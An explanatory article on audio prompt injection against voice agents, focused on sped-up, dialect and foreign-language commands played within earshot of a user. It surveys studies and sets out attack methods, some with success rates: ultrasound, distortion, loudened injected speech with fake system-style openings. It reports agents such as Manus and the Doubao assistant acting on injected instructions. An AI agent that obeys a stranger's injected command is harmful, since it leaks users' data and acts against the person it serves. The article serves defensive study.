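# Semantic-confusion audio attacks: fast, dialect and foreign-language speech that a voice agent follows and its user does not

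## What a semantic-confusion audio attack is

A semantic-confusion audio attack is a spoken command, played within range of a voice agent, that everyone nearby can hear but the agent's user cannot understand. The speech may be too fast for the user to follow, or in a dialect or foreign language the user does not know. The agent understands the command anyway and may carry it out. Liu, Li and colleagues named the category in *Piggybacking on Perception*, a July 2026 preprint, and most of the direct evidence about it still comes from their experiments.

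A customer in a café asks her phone for the weather and a route across town. While she is talking, a loudspeaker at a nearby table plays a sentence in a language she does not speak, telling the phone to share her live location with a stranger. She assumes the voice is part of somebody else's conversation and waits for her route. The phone's microphone has picked up both requests, and the software may act on the one she did not make.

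The example is a composite. Liu and colleagues had volunteers make the weather-and-route request to a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. In a separate demonstration, they got the same model to share a user's location and text the link to an attacker. They carried out that attack in an office, using ultrasound, so the café and the foreign sentence are illustrative.

The attack involves four parties. The user is the customer, whose requests the agent ought to follow. The attacker controls the loudspeaker and need not be in the room. Bystanders hear whatever the user hears, and they matter because one of them may speak the language. The agent is the software on the phone. In Liu and colleagues' version of the attack, the attacker can only play sound. He has no access to the agent's internals or hidden instructions and cannot control what the user says.

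A voice agent here means an AI system that takes spoken requests and can act on them through tools such as messaging, maps or payments. An attacker could have done little with an older assistant that only read out the weather forecast. The agent contains an audio-language model, which is a language model that takes sound as input, either directly or through a transcript.

Audio prompt injection means placing an instruction in the sound such a model hears, when the person placing it is not the user. It is possible because speech reaches the model in two roles. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, give the case of a user who wants a transcript of a recorded meeting: the recording is material to work on, the request is an order, and both may arrive as audio. An attacker who can tamper with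 the recording can try to get a piece of the material treated as an order. Chen and colleagues hid their instructions in audio that the user herself hands over. In the café the attacker's voice comes through the air and overlaps with hers, which makes it a concurrent injection. Liu and colleagues write the result as a plain sum,

y(t) = x_b(t) + x_adv(t),

where x_b is the user's speech, x_adv is the attacker's sound and y is the mixture that reaches the agent.

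A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks can use the same edits to speech. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025), for example, tests accents and foreign languages. In a jailbreak, though, the speaker is the user, who is trying to get past the model's refusal rather than keep a person from understanding the speech.

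### Hearing, understanding and acting

For the attack to work, the agent must act on the second voice and the customer in the café must not understand it, though she may hear it. Liu and colleagues measured awareness (the listener notices an unusual sound or a second voice) separately from comprehension (the listener understands what the second voice says). In their small group of volunteers, listeners could notice this kind of attack without understanding what the voice said.

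The attack can still work when users hear the audio if they have an innocent explanation for it. A voice from the next table in a café hardly needs explaining, but the same voice in an empty library at night would make most people look up, whatever the language.

A user who understands only part of a command may still be alarmed by it. Her own name or the name of a map application might be enough, and names tend to stay recognizable in translation. A listening test should therefore count an attack as a failure if the listener gets the gist, because someone who gets the gist can stop the phone. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) used this standard in *Hidden Voice Commands* to test an earlier kind of disguised command. They counted an attack as a failure if a listener's transcript had the same meaning as the command, even if the words differed.

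The user must also remain unaware of what the command was after the agent acts on it. If the phone announces "sharing your location", she learns what it was. In *Cocaine Noodles*, the earliest of the studies in this line, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the owner was not using the device at the time, and conceded that a visible screen might reveal the attack. The café customer, however, is holding her phone and waiting for an answer. Concurrent injection gives the attacker an agent that is already listening, but its user is already paying attention to it. If she asked for a route and doesn't get one, that is another clue.

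To act on the command, the model must pick it out beneath the user's voice and then treat it as an instruction rather than background talk. Liu and colleagues recorded these two steps separately in their test with volunteers, because a model can do one without the other.

### Three families of attack

Liu and colleagues sort ten methods of concurrent injection into three families, according to what a human being would make of the sound.

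Inaudible attacks put the command on frequencies at or above the limit of human hearing, around 20 kilohertz. Microphones do not respond to these frequencies in a perfectly linear way, and the distortion recreates an ordinary speech signal inside the device. The best-known example is DolphinAttack, from 2017. Liu and colleagues expect inaudible attacks to suit offices and libraries, where there is little background noise to mask an audible one.

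Audible, low-intelligibility attacks distort a command but keep it within the range of hearing. The attacker breaks the command into pulses, scrambles or inverts its frequencies, makes it sound like noise, or turns it into a whisper, hoping that a passer-by will mistake it for traffic or machinery. These attacks are intended for streets and car interiors, where people may not notice another short, odd noise.

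In a semantic-confusion attack, anybody can still recognise the command as speech. The attacker speeds it up or delivers it in a dialect or a foreign language. These methods rely on limits in what the particular listener has learned and how fast she can follow speech. The attacks are intended for places where several people talk at once, such as restaurants and cafés.

The benchmark's pairing of families with places is an expectation, not a finding from real cafés. Its 2,160 clips (216 for each method) are synthetic, so it doesn't measure whether people nearby would notice the audio.

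The borders between the families are a little unclear. Speeding up a recording changes the signal, just as scrambling does, and keeps the words in the user's own language. Whispering also leaves the words unchanged, yet it is grouped with the distortions. The grouping makes sense only in terms of each attack's intended effect on the listener, who is supposed to take a distorted command for noise and a fast one for a person talking.

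Liu and colleagues also mix two things when they describe the aim of semantic confusion, first as reducing the user's comprehension and then as a mismatch between what users attend to and what the model can interpret. Inattention and incomprehension protect the attacker in different ways. A customer absorbed in her own request may miss a command in her mother tongue, but she will understand it if she starts to listen. If the command is in a language she has never learned, listening closely won't help her understand it.

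Semantic-confusion attacks differ from the other two families in that the same clip can be hidden from one customer and obvious to another. Ultrasound is inaudible to everyone in the room, whereas a command in Portuguese is hidden only from people who know no Portuguese. The attacker therefore has to know or guess what the victim can understand, and has to hope that no bystander explains the command to her.

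### From mangled noise to ordinary speech

The idea of exploiting a gap between human and machine hearing is older than voice agents. In 2015 Vaidya and colleagues asked whether some audio would be recognised as speech by a machine but sound like noise to a person. Their title included the phrase "cocaine noodles", which Google Now, Google's assistant at the time, often recognised as its wake phrase, "OK Google". In their example, a lift's loudspeaker plays a strange sound that a passenger ignores, but the phone in her pocket recognises it as a command to text a premium-rate number or open a malicious web page. They argued that even in a quiet office people sometimes hear unexplained electronic noises and almost always ignore them.

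To make such sounds, Vaidya and colleagues kept the acoustic features that recognisers of the period used and discarded much of the rest, which human listeners also rely on. They then paid people online to transcribe the clips. More than 95 per cent transcribed the plain wake phrase perfectly. For the mangled version, the median transcript was a complete misinterpretation, even though listeners could replay the clip and earned a bonus for getting it right. The study covered only English and left other languages, especially tonal ones, to later research.

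An attacker can speak a command aloud, but an owner who overhears it may recognise it and cancel it. Carlini and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, therefore distorted their commands, under two different assumptions about what the attacker knows. When the attacker had no inside knowledge of the recogniser, listeners understood about 41 per cent of the distorted commands, against 81 per cent of plain ones, but the phones' accuracy also fell, from 85 to 60 per cent. One distorted command, an emergency call, was easier for listeners to understand than the plain recording (94 per cent against 87), although the researchers had believed it unintelligible. People who make these clips, including clips disguised by dialect, already know the words, so they are poor judges of whether others will understand them.

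But when the attacker had full knowledge of an open-source recogniser, only 1 of 377 listeners' transcripts captured the command's meaning, while the machine recognised it in 82 of 100 playings. In a further test, most listeners did not try to transcribe the sound because they did not think it was speech. However, one command took 32 hours of computing to produce. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that needed much less computing because they targeted the signal processing that nearly all recognisers share. The attacks succeeded against twelve systems without inside knowledge of any. A victim might well hear them, but only as noise.

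Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, at Oxford, moved closer to speech in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, building commands out of English speech sounds that form no English words. They first spoke one meaningless phrase to Google Assistant three times, and it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". The recogniser matched every sound to some real word and had no way to reject the input as nonsense. It also used predictions about which words follow one another, so mistaking a nonsense word for the start of a command made it more likely to recognise the rest of that command. In a small experiment with five simple target commands, such as turning on a light, they found nonsense versions that triggered the intended action and that native English speakers could not understand. The paper also describes "missense" attacks,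 in which a sentence has one meaning for the people in the room but the device accepts it as a different, unrelated command.

In *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith classified these attacks by how people perceive them. Overt attacks use plain speech and work only if the user is distracted or away. Covert attacks hide the command in silence, noise, music, nonsense or missense, and can work while the user is present. The scheme relies on people understanding the plain speech they hear, so a foreign-language command does not fit neatly into either category. It is plain speech, like an overt attack, but it can succeed in front of an attentive user.

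That assumption was reasonable when humans were better than machines at parsing speech, as Vaidya and colleagues wrote in 2015. Every attack from then to the nonsense commands relied on the recogniser accepting as a command something that was not one. Semantic confusion needs no such mistake. For foreign speech, the gap between human and machine hearing has reversed, because a current audio-language model can follow more languages than almost any one of its users. When it understands the sentence from the loudspeaker, it is working as its makers intended.

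This makes the attack easier, because the attacker no longer has to search for a sound that fools a particular recogniser. It also defeats the natural defence, which is to detect distorted audio. Carlini and colleagues could train a detector that caught their mangled commands with 99.8 per cent accuracy because mangled audio differs measurably from speech, but a clearly spoken sentence in Portuguese has no such differences to detect. Developers also cannot fix the weakness by making the model worse at Portuguese unless they are willing to stop serving the people who speak it.

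I would not push "ordinary speech" too far, however.

Liu and colleagues made the injected speech louder, compressed it to fit into the time the user was talking, and opened it with phrases that imitate a system message or the end of a task. They needed these aids because their command had to compete with a live voice, whereas the lift passenger in 2015 was silent and her phone was idle. The success rates in their benchmark are therefore for fast, dialect or foreign-language speech with these aids. A stranger's sentence from the next table might succeed much less often without them.

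## How a voice agent turns overheard speech into an action

The phone in the café records both voices together. Its software measures the sound, converts the measurements into a form that a neural network can use, passes the result to a language model and runs whichever tool the model selects. None of these steps requires the software to work out who was speaking.

### From sound to tool call

A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a voltage, which the phone measures repeatedly. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 measurements a second, enough to capture frequencies up to 8 kilohertz, the range that matters most for telling words apart. The list of measurements is called the waveform. When two people talk at once, each measurement is the sum of the contributions from both voices.

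Words are hard to find in a waveform because the same vowel produces a different waveform each time somebody says it. The software therefore cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it calculates the energy in each of several dozen frequency bands, and this set of energies is called a spectral frame. A second of sound gives about a hundred frames, so playing a command at twice the speed halves the number of frames it produces.

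Two voices meet inside these frames. If the user's speech has amplitude B in one band of one frame, and the attacker's has amplitude A, the energy of the mixture is

E = B² + A² + 2AB cos θ,

where θ measures how far the two waves are out of step. The frame stores E and keeps no record of how much came from whom. Both sentences can still survive, because speech is patchy. A vowel fills some bands and leaves others nearly empty, and people pause between words. One voice or the other dominates most of the patches, which helps a person at a party to follow either of two conversations and gives a model the same opportunity.

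The audio encoder, a neural network, turns the frames into a shorter sequence of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each vector represents a stretch of sound and some of its surroundings, so the rest of a word can help identify a blurred consonant. In a common design, a further layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for text. The model then receives them along with the developer's instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far.

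In an agent, some of the language model's output is a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a map search with a destination. A separate program reads the call and runs it. The call normally has no field for who asked, so a request to share a location looks the same whether it came from the customer or the loudspeaker. Liu and colleagues gave their models a sandbox with more than 50 tools and recorded the calls. They caution that a recorded call does not prove that a real product would have carried out the action.

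To carry out an instruction on a phone, an agent may have to operate other applications. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the Doubao Mobile Assistant, an agent with deep access to the phone's operating system. It can capture the screen and send taps and keystrokes directly. Applications cannot distinguish an agent's taps from a person's, so a messaging application cannot detect that the instruction behind a tap came from a nearby stranger.

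### Transcript first, or sound straight in

The chain above is an end-to-end system, in which sound reaches the language model without first being turned into text. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and an ordinary text model reads it. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes agents of both kinds, including some designed to turn questions about audio into questions about text.

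A plain transcript drops the speaker's identity. If the recogniser writes down both voices, the request for a route and the stranger's sentence may appear as consecutive, unlabelled lines unless the developer has added a step that labels speakers. The transcript also loses the speed of the speech unless it has time stamps. It keeps the language if the recogniser writes the words as spoken, but some recognisers translate as they go, and a Portuguese command that arrives in English no longer stands out as foreign. Dialect is even easier to lose, because recognisers tend to use standard spelling whatever the accent.

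An end-to-end model receives vectors that can carry pitch, accent, pace and even a change of voice partway through the audio, but it may not use this information. A developer has to train the model to treat a second voice as suspect, and the model also needs a way to identify the owner's voice.

A cascaded system has some advantages for a defender. The recogniser may transcribe only the louder voice, and if that voice is the user's, the attack ends there by accident. The developer can also store the transcript, search it for odd requests or show it on the screen, where the user might spot a sentence they never said. An end-to-end system need not produce a transcript. This comparison is based only on the systems' designs. Liu and colleagues tested eleven models that accept audio, but differences among those models cannot show which design is safer.

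### Nothing marks whose words carry authority

The phone records the sum y(t) = user speech + other speech and has to extract the user's speech. It cannot do this from y alone, because many different pairs of sounds add up to the same y. Source-separation software can often produce two usable tracks by using what it has learned about voices. But even a perfect separation does not show which track is the user's, because y would be the same if the user and the stranger swapped voices and sentences.

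The software can use several clues to guess which voice is the user's. The user is probably nearer and therefore louder, and her voice may match the one that woke the agent. A device with several microphones can also estimate where each voice came from. None of these clues proves who is speaking, and an attacker can make loudness misleading by turning up the volume.

Liu and colleagues assume in their threat model that the user's voice is the only source of authority and that everything else in the room is untrusted. This policy is sensible, but developers have to build it into the product, and users will not always want it. A driver asking for directions, for example, may want the agent to use the house number a passenger calls out. When a traveller uses her phone to translate what a waiter is telling her, the agent must understand the waiter without following his instructions.

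Text agents also have trouble telling instructions from data. An agent asked to summarise an email, for example, may follow instructions written in that email. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security firm Salt Labs tested this on Manus, a commercial agent, by connecting it to a Gmail account. Manus started following instructions hidden in an email and stopped only because a security mechanism flagged the action as potentially dangerous. When the researchers disguised a harmless piece of code in an unusual encoding, Manus ran it and notified the owner afterwards. The flaw has since been patched.

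The mechanism that stopped the first attempt checked for dangerous actions. It would be little help in the café, where the request to share a location is wrong only because it didn't come from the customer, who might well ask for the same thing on another day.

Zou and colleagues call the underlying fault "context mixing". They say the Doubao assistant puts the user's trusted instructions and untrusted outside material into a single context window, the input the model works from, with no boundary between them. When they asked it to check a recently received email, it clicked a link in the message without checking the address. The link failed to open, so it copied the address into a browser and went there anyway. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same arrangement more generally, with human instructions, developers' rules and input from the surroundings all becoming token embeddings,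 the vectors the model operates on.

Delivering input as audio instead of text does not restore the boundary between instructions and data. Eric (2026) argues in *多模態注入* ("multimodal injection"), a post on a Taiwanese developers' site, that a sound file or a PDF is a data format and gives its contents no authority. The post also cites the 2026 definition of prompt injection from OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. That definition includes audio as a possible source.

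Overlapping speech is harder to label by source than text. A program that fetches an email can distinguish the email's text from what the user typed, so it can label the email before passing both to the model, even if the label sometimes has no effect on the model's output. A program that records conversation in a café has a single audio stream and can't label each speaker's words until something separates the voices.

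Injected text is more likely than injected speech to reach the model. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked a planted marker through 950 runs of agents built on five leading models, recording whether the model received the injected text, kept it, passed it on and acted on it. Every model received the text in every run, and the differences in safety all arose at later stages. An audio attacker cannot count on the model receiving the command, because the user may drown it out or the encoder may garble it. A low success rate for an audio attack can therefore mean that the model missed the words, which doesn't show that it would have refused them.

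### Why the model understands more than its user

A developer trains a recogniser on recordings paired with their transcripts, and adjusts it to make the correct words more probable given the sound. In symbols, training reduces

−log p(words | sound)

across the whole collection. A recording in Cantonese counts towards this total whether or not the eventual owner of the phone speaks Cantonese. The formula contains no term for what any particular listener would have understood.

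Developers also want the system to work in kitchens and moving cars, for old people, for children and for anyone who talks fast. They collect recordings from such places and speakers, and they make more by playing existing recordings a little faster or slower, adding echo, or mixing in traffic or other people's chatter. Training on these recordings also helps the model recognize a stranger's words when the customer is talking over them.

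The maker of a voice agent wants to serve everybody, so it aims for an agent that follows every kind of speech that any of its users can follow. The café customer can follow only some of these, and an attacker can use any of the rest. Each language the maker adds makes the product useful to new customers, but it also widens the gap between what the agent follows and what most existing customers do.

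Voice agents recognise some languages and dialects better than others, because some have far more recorded speech. Recognition is only half of the problem, because developers also train voice agents to respond helpfully to spoken requests. If the training examples mostly contain one person making one request, the model gets little practice at ignoring requests that it understands but should not act on.

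### An injection study on five models

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (EMNLP 2025), Hou, He and colleagues tested how well five models ignore material that an attacker has added to an audio file. In each test, the user supplied the file with a typed prompt. The models had no tools, so a successful attack could change an answer but could not send a message or share a location.

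The study covers four scenarios. In the interference scenario, the attacker adds an everyday noise. In one example, the user asks where a short conversation about the time and a meeting probably took place. The model answers "office", but changes its answer to "bathroom" when a toilet flush is added to the recording. In the instruction scenario, which is closest to semantic confusion, the user types one question about a passage and the attacker speaks another. In the context scenario, the attacker adds a sexist generalisation to a neutral recording, and the model is then asked about the speaker's competence. In the judgement scenario, the model scores a voice's emotion or a recording's sound quality, and the attacker adds speech describing the audio as the standard for top marks.

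For the first two scenarios, Hou and colleagues report the share of attacks that failed. For the context scenario they rated the answers for harmlessness and consistency, then calculated

robustness = 1 / (1 + |change in mean rating| + |change in spread|),

which equals 1 when the injection changes neither quantity. The judgement scenario has its own index. Suppose that a model gives poor recordings an average of 1 and good ones an average of 5, and that the injection raises the poor ones to 3. The attack has closed half of the gap, so the index is about 0.5, with a correction for changes that could be due to chance.

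These are the results without any defensive prompt. Higher figures mean more resistance.

| Model | Noise: attacks failed | Spoken question: attacks failed | Biased remark | Emotion score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 26% | 3% | 0.99 | not given | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 32% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Salmonn-7B | 64% | 48% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
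| Phi-4-multimodal | 19% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

No model did well on every test. The biased remarks had almost no effect on GPT-4o-audio-preview, but the spoken question diverted it 97 times in 100. This happened even though the user's question was typed, which gave the model a clue it would not have in the café. The result is more understandable given that such a model is meant to answer spoken questions.

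The noise results are less worrying than they look, because a person who heard a toilet flush behind a conversation might also say "bathroom", and the noise contains no instruction for an agent to follow.

High scores can also be misleading. The instruction measure counts every failed attack as resistance, so a model that could not make out the spoken question scores as well as one that recognised it as an intrusion. Similarly, a model that gave every recording the same mark would score a perfect 1 on the judgement index. The paper's text also names Phi-4 as the best model on emotion, but its table shows Salmonn far ahead.

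Hou and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the answers, and had volunteers check samples of 100. On the instruction scenario, the model and the volunteers agreed between 84 and 88 per cent of the time, so the labelling is reliable enough to show large differences but not one as small as 92 versus 94 per cent. Synthetic speech does not seem to have distorted the result, since using real recordings changed the instruction figures by at most two percentage points.

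A defensive system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) raised Qwen2-Audio's resistance to the spoken question from 10 to 32 per cent, Salmonn's from 48 to 75 per cent, and GPT-4o-audio-preview's from 3 to 5 per cent. Giving the warning as audio, or as both text and audio, brought no substantial further gain.

Models that scored better on a standard instruction-following test tended to resist injections less, while models that scored better on a safety test resisted them more. Because this pattern rests on only five models, Hou and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models to strengthen each ability separately, and report that robustness moved in the same directions. This fits the account of training above, because a model that gets better at following instructions will also follow more instructions from strangers, unless it has learned whose instructions to follow.

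Resistance in this test does not reliably predict resistance in a live conversation. The injected speech came at the beginning or end of the recording and did not overlap with a user's speech. The beginning was often the more effective position. Qwen-omni-turbo resisted 92 per cent of the spoken questions in this test. In Liu and colleagues' sandbox, the same model followed more than half of the injected commands when the user's and attacker's requests overlapped and the attacker's was made louder and given a misleading opening.

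### Wake words, voice matching and confirmation

Voice assistants have long used three checks around the model. One is the wake word, a phrase that must come before a request. It keeps the device from treating every passing remark as a command, but it controls when the agent listens and does little to limit whose speech the agent then acts on. In a concurrent injection, the customer has already said the wake word herself, so the agent is already listening.

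Voice matching compares a speaker with a stored sample of the owner's voice. It comes closest to showing whether a command came from someone authorised to give it, provided the product checks the voice behind each command. If it checked only the wake phrase, it would confirm that the owner started the session but then accept a stranger's command. Liu and colleagues decided against relying on stored voices in the defence they designed, partly because many audio agents serve several people or temporary users who will never record a sample, and partly because attackers can imitate voices.

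Confirmation comes at the end of the chain. Before the agent sends money or shares a location, it states what it is about to do and waits for an answer. The customer then learns what the Portuguese command was while she can still refuse it. Manus, by contrast, notified its owner only after the code had run. If the agent accepts a spoken "yes", the reply comes through the same microphone as the original command, and the software again has to decide whose voice it was. A tap on the screen avoids that problem, but she has to look at the phone and use a hand, which a driver cannot safely do.

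## Accelerated speech

An attacker who knows that the café customer speaks only English can still give the command in English by playing it too fast for her to understand. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested followed accelerated commands in 42.32 per cent of trials on average, but that figure doesn't measure whether a person could understand the commands. The attack can work on a user who is listening only if there is a speed at which the model still recognises the words and she doesn't.

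### Three kinds of fast speech

Time compression means shortening recorded speech so that it plays faster. The simplest way is to play the recording at a higher rate, as when somebody plays a 33 rpm record at 45. If x(t) is the original sound and s is the speed factor, the listener hears

y(t) = x(st).

Playing a recording s times as fast shortens a sentence of T seconds to T/s seconds and raises every frequency f to sf. At double speed, a voice pitched at 200 hertz rises an octave to 400 hertz. The resonances that distinguish one vowel from another rise with it, and the voice sounds like a cartoon chipmunk. Plain speed-up can also remove sound needed for speech recognition. Speech software often captures nothing above 8 kilohertz, so at double speed it loses whatever was above 4 kilohertz in the original, including much of the hiss of an "s", which a person with good hearing can still hear.

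Podcast players and video sites use time compression that preserves pitch. In a common method, waveform similarity overlap-add, the software copies short overlapping pieces of the recording and places them closer together. Before adding each piece, it searches nearby for the stretch of waveform that best matches the end of the last one, so that the join is smooth. Each piece keeps its frequencies, so the speaker still sounds like herself. From here on, "compressed speech" means speech compressed without changing its pitch, unless otherwise noted.

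When people talk fast, their tongue and lips begin the next sound before finishing the current one, so many sounds never reach their full form. Fast speakers shorten vowels more than consonants, unstressed syllables more than stressed ones, and pauses most of all. In *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates*, Valentini-Botinhao, Wester and colleagues (2019) recorded a Scottish voice artist reading the same 400 sentences in several styles. When they asked her to read as fast as she could while staying intelligible, her rate rose from 4.65 to 8.1 syllables a second. The spoken parts of her sentences shrank by a factor of about 1.7 and the silences by a factor of seven.

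When a computer speeds up a recording of normal speech, it keeps every sound and only shortens it. This is why compressed normal speech is easier to follow than natural fast speech at the same rate, even though people hear natural fast speech every day. Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues found this with their own recordings, and they cite similar results from the Dutch phonetician Esther Janse and her colleagues, whose listeners reacted more slowly to natural fast speech than to compressed speech and liked it less. Janse's group also tested compressed speech at nearly three times the normal rate, and listeners understood it less well when it had the uneven rhythm of a fast talker than when it was compressed evenly.

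So an attacker hides the command from the customer better by speaking it quickly than by compressing a recording to the same pace. But fast speech is slurred, and the recogniser has to handle the slurring too.

### How fast people can follow

Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues played compressed sentences to twenty native English speakers, who typed the words they understood. When a normal reading was played at double speed, the listeners missed fewer than 5 per cent of the words. At triple speed, about 14 syllables a second, they missed 20.5 per cent. They missed 28 per cent when the researchers compressed the same speaker's fast reading to that pace.

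At triple speed, careful, over-articulated speech was harder to understand than ordinary speech, although the researchers had hoped it would survive compression better because it is easier to understand at its own pace. Listeners missed 43.6 per cent of the words when the speaker had read as if to somebody with a hearing impairment, and more than 60 per cent when she had read as if to a computer. Careful speech is slow and full of pauses, so the software had to compress it much more to reach the same pace. Many sentences were compressed beyond the fourfold limit that the software's documentation suggests, and the researchers suspect that this distorted the sound.

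A second experiment, at triple speed only, tested the effect of the pauses. When everything was compressed evenly, listeners again missed about 20 per cent of the words. Leaving the pauses at full length reduced this to 15.3 per cent, though the sentences took longer. Compressing the pauses twice as much as the words, with the total length unchanged, also reduced the number of missed words. Extra time therefore helps in either the words or the pauses, but if the length of a sentence is fixed, it is better to give more of the time to the words.

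In 2009, Ghitza and Greenberg found that listeners did badly with speech compressed by a factor of nearly three. They then cut the same compressed speech into short pieces and put silence between them. Understanding recovered dramatically as the silences approached the length that compression had removed, and fell again when they grew longer. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) describes the result and lists several later replications.

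The silences add no speech, so the compressed version already contained the words, but listeners could not take them in at that pace. One explanation is that the brain processes speech in cycles of roughly a syllable's length and loses track when syllables arrive faster than the cycles. Another is that the gaps restore the rises and falls in loudness that help people find where syllables begin. In both explanations, the limit is in the listener's timing. A machine need not have this limit, because it can store a clip and process it for as long as its makers allow.

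I would be careful about applying the 20.5 per cent figure to a café. The listeners knew the experiment was about fast speech, and nobody else was talking. They also had practice, since each heard an example of every condition before the test and then 128 fast sentences during it. Dupoux and Green (1997), in *Perceptual Adjustment to Highly Compressed Speech*, found that people get better at compressed speech over a number of sentences, that stronger compression takes longer to get used to, and that a sudden change of speaker hardly disturbs the adjustment. The café customer hears one sentence, without warning, while she is talking. It may be over before she has begun to adjust, so she could well miss more than a fifth of the words at triple speed. How much more is unknown, because none of these experiments had listeners talk over the clip.

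Many blind computer users have had years of practice with fast speech, because they set their screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud, to speeds unintelligible to a newcomer. Hertrich, Dietrich and Ackermann (2013), in *Tracking the Speech Signal*, put the rate that blind people can learn to understand at about 20 syllables a second, more than four times the normal pace of the Scottish voice artist. Blind people also have more reason than most to use a voice agent, so some of the users targeted with sped-up commands may understand them.

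The speed at which speech becomes unintelligible varies between listeners. A student who plays lectures at double speed may understand speech that a tired customer can't, and someone listening in a second language will probably stop understanding at a lower speed than either. Even in the Edinburgh experiments, where all the participants were native speakers who reported normal hearing, the researchers excluded one for making far more errors than the rest. An attacker has to guess the victim's limit, and if he guesses high to be safe, the voice agent has to follow faster speech too.

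### What speed does to a recogniser

A model's audio encoder commonly produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. If a syllable lasts d milliseconds at normal speed and each vector covers h milliseconds, the number of vectors the syllable gets at speed s is

n = d / (s × h).

A syllable of 200 milliseconds, about average for ordinary reading, fills ten vectors. It fills five at double speed, about three at triple speed, and two or three at the 20 syllables a second that practised blind listeners follow. A short consonant of 40 milliseconds fills two vectors at normal speed and shares one with its neighbours at triple speed. Each vector also reflects the surrounding sound, so the encoder retains some of the consonant, but the model has less information, and that information is less like its training examples.

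Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, gave the model SpiritLM a written sentence and its spoken version as an example, then asked it to speak a new sentence. The model did substantially worse when they played the example at double speed, but changing the example's loudness or flattening its pitch made little difference. SpiritLM processes speech in 25-millisecond units, and they suggest that fast speech packs the content into fewer units, leaving the model less to learn from.

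Ordinary recognisers also make more errors when speech is sped up, even at speeds that people follow with little trouble. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded researchers with Australian, Indian and northern Chinese accents talking in English about scientific papers. They ran the recordings through three leading recognisers, first at the original speed and then at 1.5 times that speed. The table gives the word error rates, meaning wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

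| Recogniser | Australian: normal | Australian: 1.5× | Indian: normal | Indian: 1.5× | Chinese: normal | Chinese: 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (OpenAI's service) | 18.2% | 26.0% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Phi-4 | 8.6% | 20.8% | 9.0% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 23.0% |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 25.6% | 4.1% | 17.1% | 4.4% | 22.2% |

CrisperWhisper made far fewer errors than Whisper at normal speed, but at 1.5 times that speed it was barely ahead on the Australian speaker and behind on the other two. Part of that lost advantage may come from the reference transcripts, which the researchers made by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output by hand. Any error they missed counted in its favour at normal speed. Each accent also had only one speaker, so differences between the columns show little about the accents themselves. Still, every recogniser got worse for every speaker when the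 speech was sped up, and Phi-4, which wasn't used to make the transcripts, made about twice as many errors or more.

The result depends heavily on the material. To choose a recogniser for their main experiment, Pouw and colleagues compared several sizes of Whisper on short synthetic sentences, some of them at double speed. The smaller versions did worse on the fast sentences than on the others, but the two largest, turbo and large, did not. The sentences were clearly spoken and simple, such as "the boy judged the adult", whereas Jin and colleagues used recordings of people thinking aloud about technical work. A spoken command to a phone lies somewhere between the two. It is short and simple, but it may contain the name of a person or an application, and recognisers are bad at rare words. In a separate test by Jin and colleagues, using speech that had not been accelerated, a small version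 of Whisper made errors on 45.8 per cent of technical terms and only 7.6 per cent of grammatical words.

A transcript with errors can still be good enough to act on, so a comprehension test is more useful for judging whether a model understands fast speech well enough to act on it. *PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering more than 100 languages and dialects, includes such a test. Models heard a passage and answered a multiple-choice question about it with four options. The researchers played four open models the audio at 1.2 times normal speed, using a method that also raised the pitch. On major languages such as English and Mandarin, accuracy changed by between +0.2 and −3.2 percentage points. The largest fall was 8.8 points, for one model on Chinese dialects.

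That result is reassuring for people who talk fast, but it is weak evidence about the attack. Sped up 1.2 times, the Scottish voice artist would reach about 5.6 syllables a second, which listeners would still follow easily. The model can also use the context in a long passage to correct a misheard word, but a one-sentence command has very little context.

### Do people and models fail together?

Suppose that at speed s a person understands a command with probability H(s) and the model recognises it with probability M(s). If the two are independent, the chance that the model gets the command and the person doesn't is

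M(s) × (1 − H(s)).

An attack that relies on speed alone works well only at speeds where the model understands much more than people do. If a model understands 80 per cent of commands at a speed where people understand 20 per cent, and the two are independent, the model will understand a command that the user does not 64 per cent of the time. If both have the same probability p of understanding a command, the chance is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 25 per cent. The chance is lower still if the same clips are hard for both, which seems likely because mumbled words are hard for people and models alike.

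Errors also matter more for the agent than for a human listener. Someone who misses two words out of ten probably still gets the gist, but the same errors may lead an agent to text the wrong person or nobody.

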